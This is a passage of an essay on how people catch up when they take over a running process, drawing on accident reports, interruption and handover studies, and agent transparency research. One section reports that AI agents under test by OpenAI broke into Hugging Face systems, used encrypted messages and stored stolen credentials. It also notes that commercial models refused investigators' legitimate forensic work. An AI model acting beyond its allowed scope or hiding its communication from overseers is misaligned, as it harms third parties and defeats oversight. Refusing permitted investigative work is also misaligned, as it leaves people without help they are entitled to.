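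The students were recalling plans they had made themselves, in a game that had stayed paused until they returned. An operator who takes over from a machine may have no plan to recall, and the process has kept running. She will probably need longer than 15 seconds, but this experiment doesn't show how much longer.

The driving times don't transfer to a plant either, partly because they depend on how fast things move. A driver can often see within seconds that another car is getting closer. If the tank from earlier is losing 5 litres a second, its level falls by 0.3 percentage points a minute, so a gauge that shows only whole percentages can take over three minutes to change. An operator with a graph of the past hour doesn't have to wait for this. But a split pipe and an open transfer line look the same on the graph, so the operator still has to find the cause. A driver can usually avoid a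 stationary car without knowing why it stopped. The quarter to half an hour that Bainbridge reported for plant operators is therefore compatible with 7 to 20 seconds on a motorway, but the driving experiments don't confirm it.

The order in which drivers regain control and understanding is more likely to apply to other work than the times are. People can reach the controls before they know what is around them, and they know where things are before they know how those things are changing. Software is a partial exception, because a stopped program doesn't change while the developer reads it. A developer who wrote the program herself and left only to answer the phone may recover much as the students did. But if an agent wrote it overnight, she has to work out the plan behind it for the first time, and neither the interruption experiment nor the driving experiments measured how long that takes.

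## Why complete records do not help in time

Even if the newcomer at the tank receives a complete log of the morning when the alarm sounds, he can't use it immediately. He first has to find the entries that matter, put them in order, work out which event caused which, and discard the false leads. Then he has to check his conclusion against the tank, which has kept changing while he read.

Suppose the log has 600 entries, and the only ones that matter show the inlet valve opening wider and the pump in the pit running more. The lack of an entry for opening the transfer line also matters, but the person taking over can't find that by searching, because they have to think of the entry before they can notice that it's missing.

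The order of the log entries can mislead him too. The log shows the pump speeding up at 8:55 and the inflow rising at 9:00, so he may conclude that rain had filled the pit before anything happened to the tank. But the pump's times come from its own clock, which runs ten minutes slow. The pump sped up at 9:05, five minutes after the inflow rose, as he would expect if the tank were leaking into the pit.

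Working out what caused what is harder still, because the log records only the effects of the split in the pipe, not the split itself. The first of these effects is something the controller did. The operator also has to decide whether a hot motor nearby and an open door are related. If all this takes ten minutes and the tank is losing 5 litres a second, the level will have dropped another three percentage points, and a colleague may have closed a valve in the meantime.

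A computer can sort the log entries if the clocks agree, and it can instantly find entries about the pump if the operator knows to ask for them. But linking related entries and discarding irrelevant ones depend on the explanation the operator already has in mind, so a better log speeds up these tasks least.

### When the log grows faster than anyone can read it

A log also gets longer while a person reads it. If the backlog is B entries, the person reads r entries a minute and a new ones arrive every minute, then:

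time to catch up = B ÷ (r − a)

An operator who spends five seconds on each entry reads 12 a minute. If he starts 100 entries behind and 6 new ones arrive every minute, he needs about 17 minutes to catch up. If 10 arrive every minute, he needs 50 minutes, and if 12 or more arrive, he never catches up. These times cover only reading the entries, not thinking about what they mean. In practice he would skip most of them, but that is safe only if he can tell which ones to skip.

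Events often speed up just as the operator's work increases. Woods and Patterson (2000) describe this pattern, which they call escalation, in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*. A fault spreads along the connections in a plant and sets off many alarms, so the operator has more readings to watch and more explanations to compare. He also has to protect the equipment, change the plan, and contact people who may be affected or know something useful. Once he starts to act, he has to separate the effects of the fault from those of his own corrections.

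On an ordinary day, a system that needs some of its operator's attention causes no trouble, because the operator has attention to spare. In an emergency, the operator needs that attention for other tasks. Woods and Patterson think designers miss this partly because emergencies are rare, and partly because operators hide the problem by working around the system when they get busy.

Even a record that a program has already interpreted may come too late to be useful. Expert systems that diagnosed faults are one example. Users were reluctant to accept a diagnosis without knowing the reasons, so developers added explanations. The explanation arrived all at once after the program had finished, when operators were already testing their own ideas and dealing with new alarms. To use it, they had to look away from the process and combine the program's conclusion with the information on their other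 displays. Many operators ignored the programs. The nuclear industry had already had a similar experience in the early 1980s, when it tried to automate diagnosis by other methods and gave up.

Ground controllers coped well with a leak on the space shuttle. Several minutes after launch, one of them noticed an unexpected drop in the hydraulic fluid of an auxiliary power unit, and the team recognised a leak at once. They first had to decide whether to abandon the ascent. A quick calculation showed that the leak was slower than the limit set in advance for doing so, and the flight went on. Other decisions were less urgent. The controllers changed the order in which the crew would shut down the power units, to learn more about the fault, and later met the engineers who had designed the units to discuss whether the planned docking with the Mir space station could go ahead.

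The controllers could make the urgent decision without fully understanding the leak, because one calculation was enough. Woods and Patterson base their account of escalation on real and simulated incidents that they and their colleagues observed. They don't measure how fast the demands rise, so their account explains why a record might be hard to use in an emergency but doesn't show how much time people lose as a result.

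### Removing data is not enough

Woods, Patterson and Roth (2002), in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, ask why successive waves of technology have made data overload worse instead of curing it. They think the deeper difficulty is working out what the data mean, because the meaning of a reading depends on the other readings and on what the person wants and expects. Designers could solve the problem by taking things off the screen if it were only clutter, or by giving some of the work to a machine if it were only too much work for one person.

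A low-flow alarm is unimportant on a pump that somebody has just stopped but urgent on one that should be running. Always showing the alarm adds needless alarms and always hiding it is dangerous, so a designer does better to hide it only when the pump is off. But she has to anticipate every such combination, and the accidents that confuse operators most are likely to include some she didn't think of.

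Woods and colleagues also argue that data must be organised before people can select from it. People are good at picking out what matters in a scene that already has some structure, such as a room full of separate objects, but poor at doing so when there is no structure. A list of alarms in order of arrival has little of that structure. Woods and colleagues recommend displays that place each reading next to the relationships, events and contrasts that matter in that kind of work. For the tank, the display could simply show the inflow and outflow as two bars side by side, so that an operator could see the missing 15 litres a second without searching for it.

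Data overload is partly a design problem that good engineers can fix, and the accidents below give some support for this view. But someone has to choose which two bars to display before the pipe splits. The paper bases its diagnosis on research on perception and on practical cases, and it doesn't test whether such displays would work for a fault that nobody had foreseen.

### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater, and the turbine and the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure opened a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. President Carter ordered an inquiry, and the Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's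 Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* concluded that equipment failures, poor training and the staff's mistakes had turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident.

About a hundred alarms went off within minutes of the start of the Three Mile Island accident. Craig Faust, one of the two operators at the controls, later told the Kemeny Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. A shift supervisor testified that even before the accident, the panel had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. An operator who sees that many on a normal day learns that most of them don't call for action.

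The printer that listed the alarms couldn't keep up with them. Hanover College's *Three Mile Island*, a set of teaching notes, says that it printed one item every four seconds and that more than 100 alarms went off in two minutes. It would have printed only 30 lines in that time, and the hundredth alarm would have come out nearly five minutes late. The commission found that the printer later fell more than two and a half hours behind and at one point jammed. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, says the backlog had reached an hour when an operator cleared it, losing most of the data for about 90 minutes of the accident. These figures may describe different moments, but any of these delays would have made the printout useless to someone who had to act at once.

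A faster printer would hardly have helped, because the alarms it listed were already lit in front of the operators. They misunderstood what was happening. The water level in the pressurizer was rising, so they believed the cooling system held too much water. They had been trained to keep the pressurizer from filling completely, because filling it would eliminate the cushion of steam that controls the pressure. So less than five minutes after the accident began, they cut back the emergency pumps that were adding cooling water.

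The reactor was losing water through the open valve. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the accident would have been "a relatively insignificant incident" if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, which they could have done without understanding what was wrong.

Several readings could have shown the operators that the relief valve was still open. BTW Media lists the hot drain pipe behind the valve, the falling pressure of the cooling water, the rising radiation inside the containment building and the water collecting in the sump at its bottom. The operators did check the drain pipe's temperature. It reached 285°F, and under one of the plant's emergency procedures 200°F was a sign that the valve was open. But they knew that a valve had been leaking slightly for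 some time, which kept the pipe warm, and that the relief valve had just opened, which would have heated it further. These were reasonable explanations for a high reading, so the crew could keep believing that the relief valve had closed.

The most telling evidence came from reading temperature and pressure together. Water at 580°F stays liquid at the plant's normal pressure of about 2,150 pounds per square inch, but it boils if the pressure falls below about 1,330. The control room had gauges for both, but the commission pointed out that nothing on the panel combined them to show that the cooling water was turning to steam. An operator with a steam table could have worked it out in a minute or two if he had thought to ask whether the water was boiling.

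Misleading data also played a large part. A light on the control panel went out when the control system sent the valve the command to close, whether or not the valve closed. With an indicator of the valve's actual position, the operators might have ended the emergency within minutes. After the accident, the US nuclear regulator required plants to install such indicators, along with displays showing how close the cooling water was to boiling. The decision to add these two well-chosen readings supports the sceptic who blames design.

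The way the leak ended is also awkward for the claim. Operators shut a second valve behind the stuck one about two hours and 20 minutes after the accident began. One account credits a suggestion from Brian Mehler, a shift supervisor who had only recently arrived. Another credits a question asked by telephone by an engineer at the company that had built the reactor. If Mehler deserves the credit, a newcomer understood the problem before the people who had watched it from the start. He looked at a few current readings without going through the backlog, and he hadn't spent two hours explaining away the evidence from the drain pipe.

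Three Mile Island is strong evidence that people can have the data they need and still misunderstand what is happening, and that a fuller record would not have helped the operators. It is weaker evidence that newcomers need longer than people already in the loop, because the operators had over two hours, which should have been enough time to compare two gauges. They needed a reason to doubt their explanation more than they needed extra time.

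### Milford Haven

The explosion at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales, on 24 July 1994, followed a similar course. An electrical storm upset the plant in the morning, and the explosion came about five hours later. According to the 1997 report by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve had stuck shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. The vessel overfilled, and liquid escaped into the pipes that led to the refinery's flare, which could not handle it. A pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable material, and the resulting cloud exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

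In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every two to three seconds. If each alarm needed ten seconds of one person's attention, that was about 46 minutes of work. Two people who did nothing else would have finished fewer than half of them in the 11 minutes, and would have had no time to consider why the alarms were sounding.

The flood of alarms explains only why the operators couldn't catch up at the end. In the hours before that, they lacked a useful summary of the process. The regulator also criticised the displays for giving no overview, and recommended that plants show how much material is going into a unit and how much is coming out, which allows the same subtraction as for the tank. With those figures, an operator might have seen that the vessel was filling long before the final 11 minutes, whatever the display showed about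 the valve.

### When the data really are missing

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 better supports the explanation that people simply lack data. FirstEnergy, which ran part of the grid in Ohio, lost its alarm software shortly after 2:15 p.m. The software gave no sign that it had failed, and a joint US and Canadian task force found in its 2004 final report that the control-room operators did not know they were working without alarms.

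Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and switched off automatically. Each failure moved more power onto the remaining lines. No alarm sounded in the control room, and the operators took the silence to mean the grid was healthy. They discounted outside calls about signs of trouble because nothing on their own screens seemed to confirm them. Shortly before 4:06 a fourth line switched off, the failure spread across the region within minutes, and about 50 million people lost power. The task force thought the operators might have prevented the blackout by cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed.

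The operators had about an hour after the first line was lost. They knew the grid, so three plain messages, each naming a line that had gone out of service, would have given them most of the information they needed. In this case the missing alarm limited them, and restoring it would probably have saved far more time than any help with interpretation.

Measurements from the grid still reached FirstEnergy's computers, though, so an operator who opened the right display could have found the failed lines. But the part of the system that picked out a few events and called attention to them had stopped, so nobody had a reason to look. An alarm system can fail people by selecting almost nothing, as in Ohio, or by selecting almost everything, as at Milford Haven.

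### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigation afterwards gives some idea of how long it takes to turn a very large set of computer logs into an explanation, although the investigators were not taking over a task from the agents and most of them had no deadline of minutes or hours.

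The dates for OpenAI come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and Hugging Face gave its own account as events unfolded.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it learned or did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | An alert leads staff to unusual activity in a test run; they see no need to stop it |
| 5 July | OpenAI | A second alert leads staff to unauthorised changes in an internal service, which they take offline |
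| 13–16 July | Hugging Face | It detects the intrusion, then discloses it on the 16th without knowing which AI model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI | It asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI | A new alert points to unexpected behaviour in a test; nobody yet connects it with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI | It finds evidence that its own agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
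| 21 July | OpenAI | It tells the public |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | It publishes a detailed timeline |

On 17 July, OpenAI was asking about an attack that its own agents had carried out. It made the connection three days later, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response to the attack. This shows a limit of complete records, since each company could have read all of its own logs without finding the match, which required comparing an item from one company's logs with an item from the other's.

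The people who handled the alerts of 27 June and 5 July couldn't connect them with the intrusion at Hugging Face, because it hadn't happened yet. With hindsight, the alerts look like obvious warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions over four and a half days, 9 to 13 July, and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's description of how it did this. Staff took the agents' own logs from an outside machine the agents had used, worked out which commands the logs recorded, and matched these with Hugging Face's logs. Many of the agents' messages were encrypted, and staff used an AI model, GLM-5.2, to help decipher them.

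Reading the list once takes about 49 hours at ten seconds per action. Reading one entry from each group would take about 17 hours, but someone would have to group the actions first.

When a person starts reading matters as well as how fast he reads. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives 7,677 actions for the busiest day, 11 July. Reading those at ten seconds each takes a little over 21 hours, so a team working in shifts could just have kept pace with the agents even that day. A person who started at midnight at the end of that day, having read nothing, would have had 12,591 actions to read, with more arriving. Without sleeping, he would have finished about ten hours after the agents' last recorded action.

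Someone could have kept pace with the log and still not understood it. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that the path that worked was hidden among thousands of failed attempts. A person reading the log live would have seen one failed attempt after another, with no sign of which one was about to matter. False leads are much easier to discard afterwards, when the reader knows where the path ended.

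Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own AI agents went through the log in hours, when the work would usually take days. This is the company's estimate, and it didn't compare the agents with a human team. The staff also lost time at the start because the commercial AI models they tried first refused the work. Those models' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers. The detailed timeline appeared two weeks after the intrusion ended, but that interval also includes writing and checking, so it doesn't measure how long the staff needed to understand what had happened.

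Outside investigators had an even larger record. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Two of the investigators work for METR, which tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and written, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

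Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Tokens are the fragments of text that AI models read and write. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If every transcript were only that long, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time.

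All five jobs gave them trouble. The transcripts had start and end times but no times for single actions, so the investigators had to estimate the order of events, and they checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved the exact times. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, and they revised their account considerably when they received the rest. They took "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A small part of the record was also missing or unreliable. The investigators talked to nine OpenAI researchers about the incident and about how the company had put the data together. This suggests that even with over a thousand transcripts, they needed people to explain what they were reading.

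The investigators wanted to know why the agents had acted as they did, which is a far bigger question than whether to shut down a test. So this isn't a fair measure of how quickly someone could have stopped the agents. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July, within hours of finding the link and long before anyone could explain them in detail.

### What the same records are good for afterwards

Investigators can spend weeks on a question that an operator has seconds to answer, and they can go back to the record each time their explanation changes. The captain of Air France 447 could not have used the flight recorders in time, but the BEA based its account of the flight's last minutes on them after they were recovered from the seabed almost two years later.

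A record is less useful for reconstructing events afterwards if its routine entries are missing. When the alarm printout at Three Mile Island lost part of its record of the accident, investigators had to rely more on other instruments and on what tired people remembered. Hugging Face could not have separated the path that worked from the failed attempts if it had kept only the events that seemed important at the time.

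The operator needs a few selected readings, but the investigator needs the complete record in case the selection was wrong. A designer who cut the tank's log down to what an operator needs in an emergency would keep the level, inflow and outflow, and would very likely discard the records of the pump in the pit.

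## Replays, change lists and briefings compared

A person who returns to a running process can catch up without reading the whole log by watching a fast recording of what they missed, reading a list of what changed, or asking someone who was there. When researchers tested a fast recording, it made people slower than having no help at all, even though it showed every event in order.

### Fifty aircraft and five displays

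St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005), in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, had 35 people guard a ship in a simulated sea much like the Persian Gulf. The map showed about 50 aircraft at any time, and participants had to report any change that might mean a threat. About half of these changes were aircraft crossing one of three rings around the ship, at 75, 50 and 25 miles. A quarter were new aircraft. The rest were harder to see, such as a sudden descent, a turn towards the ship or a departure from an air lane. Participants reported a change by clicking on the aircraft and then on what had changed.

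Each participant worked through three 15-minute scenarios with an average of 36 changes in each. The screen went blank without warning five times per scenario, three times for 30 seconds and twice for two minutes. During these interruptions, participants rated their workload while the aircraft kept moving. One or two changes happened during a short interruption and five or six during a long one.

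The researchers randomly assigned about seven people to each of five displays. Smallman and St. John later reported most of the percentages below in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*.

| Display | What it added to the map | Changes reported | Wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | Nothing | About 60% | In between |
| Replay | A rerun since the last interruption, at 20 times normal speed | About 60% | In between |
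| Marked replay | The same rerun, with a red triangle on each aircraft as it changed | Nearly 80% | In between |
| Markers | Red triangles that stayed until the person reported the change | Nearly all | Most |
| List | A table giving the time, the aircraft and a short description of each change | 100% | Fewest |

Over the whole task, people with the list responded 57 per cent faster than people with no aid. After an interruption, they took about 10 seconds to report each change, compared with 23 seconds for people with no aid and 32 for people with the plain replay. Most of the 10 seconds was probably because they had several changes to report at once, since they reported a change that happened in front of them in about one second.

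These averages count only the changes that people reported correctly, so they make the two slower displays look better than they were. Replay users reported only half of the changes that happened while they were away, and people with no aid did about as badly.

St. John and colleagues blame the slower responses on the time people spent replaying. A replay of a two-minute interruption lasts only six seconds, but people ran it several times per interruption, probably because one viewing wasn't enough. In those six seconds, some 50 aircraft move at once and five or six of them do something that matters, and people are bad at spotting such changes. Psychologists have found that a brief blank screen between two pictures can hide a prominent difference between them, an effect called change blindness, and that people also miss striking events in plain view if they are attending to something else.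 A replay gives people a second chance to see a change, but they still have to be looking at the right aircraft. They also aren't watching the live map during the replay, which in effect lengthens the interruption.

People kept using the replay anyway. They started it 31 times in the first scenario, 34 in the second and 31 in the third, or about six times per interruption. St. John and colleagues attribute this to a naive faith in realistic displays. They may be right, but these people also had no other aid, and nobody showed them how much they were missing.

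### Why the list worked

The markers help to explain the list's success because they showed people which aircraft had changed but not how. If an aircraft was just inside a ring, people could guess that it had recently crossed it. A sudden descent left no such trace on the map, so people often guessed wrong. The list showed both which aircraft had changed and how, and its users reported descents and turns as quickly as ring crossings.

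This was possible only because the researchers had decided beforehand which changes were significant. They taught their definition to the participants and used it both to fill the list and to score the reports. The list therefore contained every right answer and nothing else, and its users mostly had to copy it. The comparison with the replay is still informative, because the recording contained all the same answers and people couldn't find them in time. But the perfect score depended on a perfect list, and in real work a list will leave out some important changes and include some that don't matter.

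Smallman and St. John suggest setting the criteria by studying the task and interviewing users, who might say that they care about an aircraft's altitude only when it drops below 10,000 feet. This works for dangers users can imagine, but nobody at the tank would have named the pump in the pit as one.

The study also measured whether people knew what had changed, not whether they knew why. Nobody asked them why an aircraft had turned towards the ship, or where it would be in five minutes. For the tank, a good change list might have two lines, "inflow has risen" and "pump is running more often". The newcomer could read it in seconds instead of searching 600 log entries, but he would still have to decide between a leak and a transfer. The list wouldn't include the steady level or the missing entry for the transfer line, because neither is a change. It would also show the two events in the wrong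 order, because the pump's clock is slow.

### How the list is laid out

An earlier experiment by the same researchers shows that a list's content isn't the only thing that matters. Students looked for the most threatening changes, both while watching the map and after a minute of mental arithmetic. Those with no aid identified only 34 per cent of the critical changes, and their confidence in their own ability fell by 26 per cent after they tried the task.

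A plain text list beside the map improved performance, but students still had to collect the separate entries for each aircraft and then find that aircraft on the map. Adding red circles to the map brought no further gain. Performance did improve further when the list was linked to the map, so that selecting a row highlighted the aircraft and every other change it had made. With the linked list, students identified changes on a crowded map 80 per cent faster than students with no aid and 40 per cent faster than students with the circles.

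St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, used these results to advise designers. They recommend that software detect changes automatically, announce them without intruding, let people sort them by priority, and keep the details off the main display until someone asks for them. They make an exception for someone who has just returned. In a test with people supervising a military mission, showing new messages on the map immediately worked better than making people call them up.

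Their paper divides recovery from an interruption into four stages: preparing for it, remembering what one was doing, detecting what has changed, and fitting the changes into the situation well enough to choose a response. All of its advice is about detecting changes. People come to understand the situation mostly in the last stage, and a change list helps there only by leaving them more time.

### Supervisors of several drones

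Experiments with drones come closer to a takeover, because the participants had to decide what to do. Suppose a dangerous area appears on a drone's route while its supervisor is out of the room. The map shows only where the area is now, so passing to the north or to the south looks equally safe. If the area has been drifting south, north is the better choice, but the supervisor can know this only from a record of the area's earlier positions.

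In 2006, Scott, Mercier and colleagues used decisions like this to test an improved replay, in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. They thought St. John's version had failed partly because it didn't highlight events and gave users no control over what they watched. However, one of the two replays in St. John's experiment did highlight events. The new display had a timeline with a symbol for each event. One group could click on a symbol to see the map as it was at that moment, another could also play any stretch of the recording, and a third had neither option.

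Nine students each supervised four drones and left the room six times for about two minutes. Those with a timeline noticed 90 per cent of the events they had missed, compared with 75 per cent for those without, but they didn't recover significantly faster. The researchers report a significant gain in accuracy on simple decisions, although their p-value of 0.102 is just above the lenient threshold of 0.1 that they had chosen. They found no reliable difference on complex decisions, where the history mattered. With only nine people, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, so it is weak evidence for or against the timeline.

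The next attempt, a timeline of important events, also disappointed. In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations* (Wan, Scott and Cummings, 2007), 12 people commanded a team of simulated drone operators protecting a convoy, and half of them had the timeline on a small tablet. It brought no significant gain in speed or accuracy, and only two people ever clicked on it. Most participants compared the map with what they remembered, which was possible after an interruption of only a minute. Three of the six people with the timeline asked for data from a surveillance aircraft after the link to it had gone down, although the timeline showed the failure.

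Farzan Sasangohar then made the test harder in *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)* (2009). He doubled the interruption to two minutes and filled it with an absorbing puzzle, finding a place on a world map from a few hints. He also wrote more demanding missions and trained participants to a minimum standard. Each of the 24 participants commanded one mission with the timeline and one without. They took their first action after an average of 9.8 seconds with the timeline and 28.0 seconds without it. They also made better simple and complex decisions with it, so they weren't just acting sooner on less information.

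This is the best evidence that a short, selected history can help people act well after an interruption. Several things had changed since the previous study, so it is hard to say which made the timeline useful. It could work partly because its designers had built it around the commander's decisions. It showed four kinds of event: attacks on the convoy, lost drones, air strikes scheduled too late, and failed communication links. A commander who saw that a drone was gone could send another along its route without knowing what had destroyed it. The commanders had also been running the mission themselves two minutes earlier and still had their plans in mind, unlike someone who takes over from a machine.

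In a second study, Sasangohar moved the timeline from the tablet to the main map. Most of the 14 participants preferred it there, but they were no faster or more accurate overall.

### A better briefing in the same time

A colleague who was there can choose what to mention according to who is listening, which no list can do. Hospitals depend on this at every change of shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested a programme called I-PASS for junior doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The name is a checklist for the briefing:

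- **I**llness severity
- **P**atient summary
- **A**ction list
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans, meaning what could go wrong and what to do if it does
- **S**ynthesis by the receiver

For the last item, the incoming doctor asks questions and repeats the main points to show they have understood. The outgoing operator gave the newcomer a contingency plan by telling him to look for a leak if the transfer hadn't finished by eleven.

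The researchers counted errors in 10,740 admissions, over six months before the programme was introduced and the same six months of the year after. Medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 admissions. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were simply easier to treat.

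After the programme, the doctors passed on more of what mattered, but the spoken briefings took about as long, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4 before. This suggests that the time someone needs to understand a case can vary, and it seems to depend heavily on what they hear first.

The study had no control group of hospitals that carried on as before, although the nine started at different times. The nurses who collected the reports of errors knew which period they were in, but the doctors who classified the errors didn't. The programme also included workshops, role play, feedback from senior doctors and a poster campaign, so the checklist may not explain all of the improvement. Three of the nine hospitals showed no significant improvement, and the error rate rose somewhat at two of those three.

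The changes by type of error are mixed evidence that better briefings improved doctors' understanding of their patients. Diagnostic errors fell by more than a third, as one would expect if understanding had improved, while medication errors, about half of the total at the start, barely changed. But errors in taking patients' histories and examining them fell from 43 to none. Better briefings alone are unlikely to explain so complete a drop, and a change in how people recorded or classified errors may have contributed.

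Amy Starmer, who led the study, told HealthDay in *Better Physician Communication at Shift Change Reduces Errors* that the method can be adapted to other hospitals and to nurses and surgeons, but the paper leaves open whether it works outside children's wards. The findings are even less certain to apply to an emergency takeover, because these doctors took over at a scheduled time and most of their patients weren't in the middle of a crisis. The doctors also had a briefing and written notes in both periods, so the study compares better briefings with ordinary ones, not briefings with records.

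### Questions from the incoming person

People in other high-risk jobs brief each other differently. In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) reviewed 422 hours of earlier observations from NASA's mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto, looking for 21 ways of making a handover more reliable.

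Briefings typically took 10 minutes in mission control, 10 to 15 in the nuclear plants, 5 to 10 at the railway and 1 to 5 in the ambulance centre, where many were for someone covering a short break. The nuclear figure is close to Bainbridge's quarter of an hour, but in both cases people weren't pressed for time.

In all four settings, the two people talked face to face, and the incoming person also looked at the current state of the system. Nuclear operators call this walking the board, which means going along the control panels to check the readings and alarms. Most also read recent log entries before the briefing, which gave them something to ask about.

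In 16 handovers between mission controllers, observers counted 75 questions. Most asked for details, raised a new topic or checked that the listener had understood. Eight were attempts to catch a mistake, such as "Do you know that for sure?" An incoming person is well placed to ask this because they haven't spent the shift defending an explanation. This may be how a late arrival helped at Three Mile Island. Eight questions are too few to show how often newcomers catch a real error, but they show that a briefing, unlike a recording, also gives the listener a chance to correct the speaker.

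Mission controllers also explained their positions on decisions that someone might reopen. One told his replacement that the crew should switch off a leaking power unit during the shuttle's return to Earth, to avoid relying on equipment that might fail. Because the replacement knew the reason, he could defend the recommendation, not just repeat it, if another team challenged it.

Patterson and colleagues never saw anyone repeat the information back or go through it in the same order every time, although both are part of I-PASS. Experienced controllers who share one job may need such routines less than junior doctors with a dozen patients each, or these workplaces may be missing an easy improvement. The observations don't show which is true, because the researchers recorded what people did but not whether it prevented errors. They had also collected the observations for other purposes, so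 they may have missed some practices.

Several of these habits require time. The outgoing mission controller stayed for an hour after the briefing and could correct any misunderstandings. In all four settings, people finished short critical jobs before they handed over. An automated system that has reached its limits usually can't delay the handover. The crew of Air France 447 didn't have an hour to spare, and they couldn't explain to their captain what was happening.

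### Displays of a machine's reasoning

If a machine has been doing the work, there may be no colleague to ask. Designers can instead have the machine display what it is doing and why, a feature they call transparency. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a three-level model of transparency. Level 1 shows the machine's current actions and goals, level 2 adds the reasons for them, and level 3 adds the machine's prediction of what will happen next. These levels answer the three questions that Earl Wiener said pilots most often ask about their automation.

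For the tank's controller, the display might look like this:

| Level | What the display shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Holding the level at 62 per cent; inflow now 55 litres a second |
| 2 | Inflow raised from 40 because the level kept dipping |
| 3 | Inlet valve fully open in two and a half hours if the inflow keeps rising at this rate |

The last line assumes that the inflow is rising by one litre a second every ten minutes, towards the valve's limit of 70. An operator who read it would be warned long before the low-level alarm. But the controller has no information about pipes or transfer lines, so it can give the dipping level as a reason but can't explain what is causing the dip. If its gauge were faulty, all three lines would be wrong but still consistent with each other.

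*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes the model's use with a robot squad member, a program that coordinates several robots for one person, and a program that recommends plans. It also argues that machines that work as teammates need information about the person in return.

Bhaskara's *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* reviews experiments on performance, response time, awareness and workload. Together with other reviews and meta-analyses, it suggests that transparency can help people judge more accurately when to rely on a machine, without slowing their decisions or making the work feel harder, even though it puts more information on the screen. In an experiment with several autonomous systems at once, people with more transparent displays reported a lower workload and better situation awareness.

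van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, tested the idea on 34 ship's navigators, who had to interpret information from a system that steers ships clear of collisions and groundings. van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on awareness and performance in collision avoidance, but none on workload, and recommends showing operators the reasoning of such systems.

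Other experiments have found no benefit to awareness. In one for the US Army, some people saw part of a machine's actions and reasoning, while others also saw its projections. The groups didn't differ significantly in their workload or in their answers to questions about the situation. Trust in the machine rose in only one of the three groups. The benefit probably depends on the task and on how well the information fits into the display people already use, much as it did for the drone commanders.

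Most of this evidence also concerns people who judge a machine's advice while the machine is working. It doesn't show how quickly they could take over after a failure, when the display may depend on the same faulty measurements. On Air France 447, a message that the computers had rejected the airspeeds would have saved little time, because one copilot worked this out almost at once. A projection that the aircraft would stall if its nose stayed up might have helped more, but the crew could have missed or disbelieved it, as they may have with the stall warning.

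## Having an AI read the record and brief the person

The newcomer at the tank needs about ten minutes to work through 600 log entries. An AI model could read them in seconds and write him a short briefing: "The inflow has risen from 40 to 55 litres a second while the level has stayed flat. The pump in the pit has been running six times as often since about nine. The log has no entry for opening the transfer line. I suspect a leak."

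The best reply to the claim that understanding limits people who take over from an automated system is to have an AI read the record and brief them. This reply accepts that no person can read the record in time. An AI could read a growing log fast enough to keep a briefing up to date and ready for when the alarm sounds. In principle, a program could have prepared the few facts that the captain of Air France 447 needed before he returned to the cockpit.

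### Coding agents that finish each other's work

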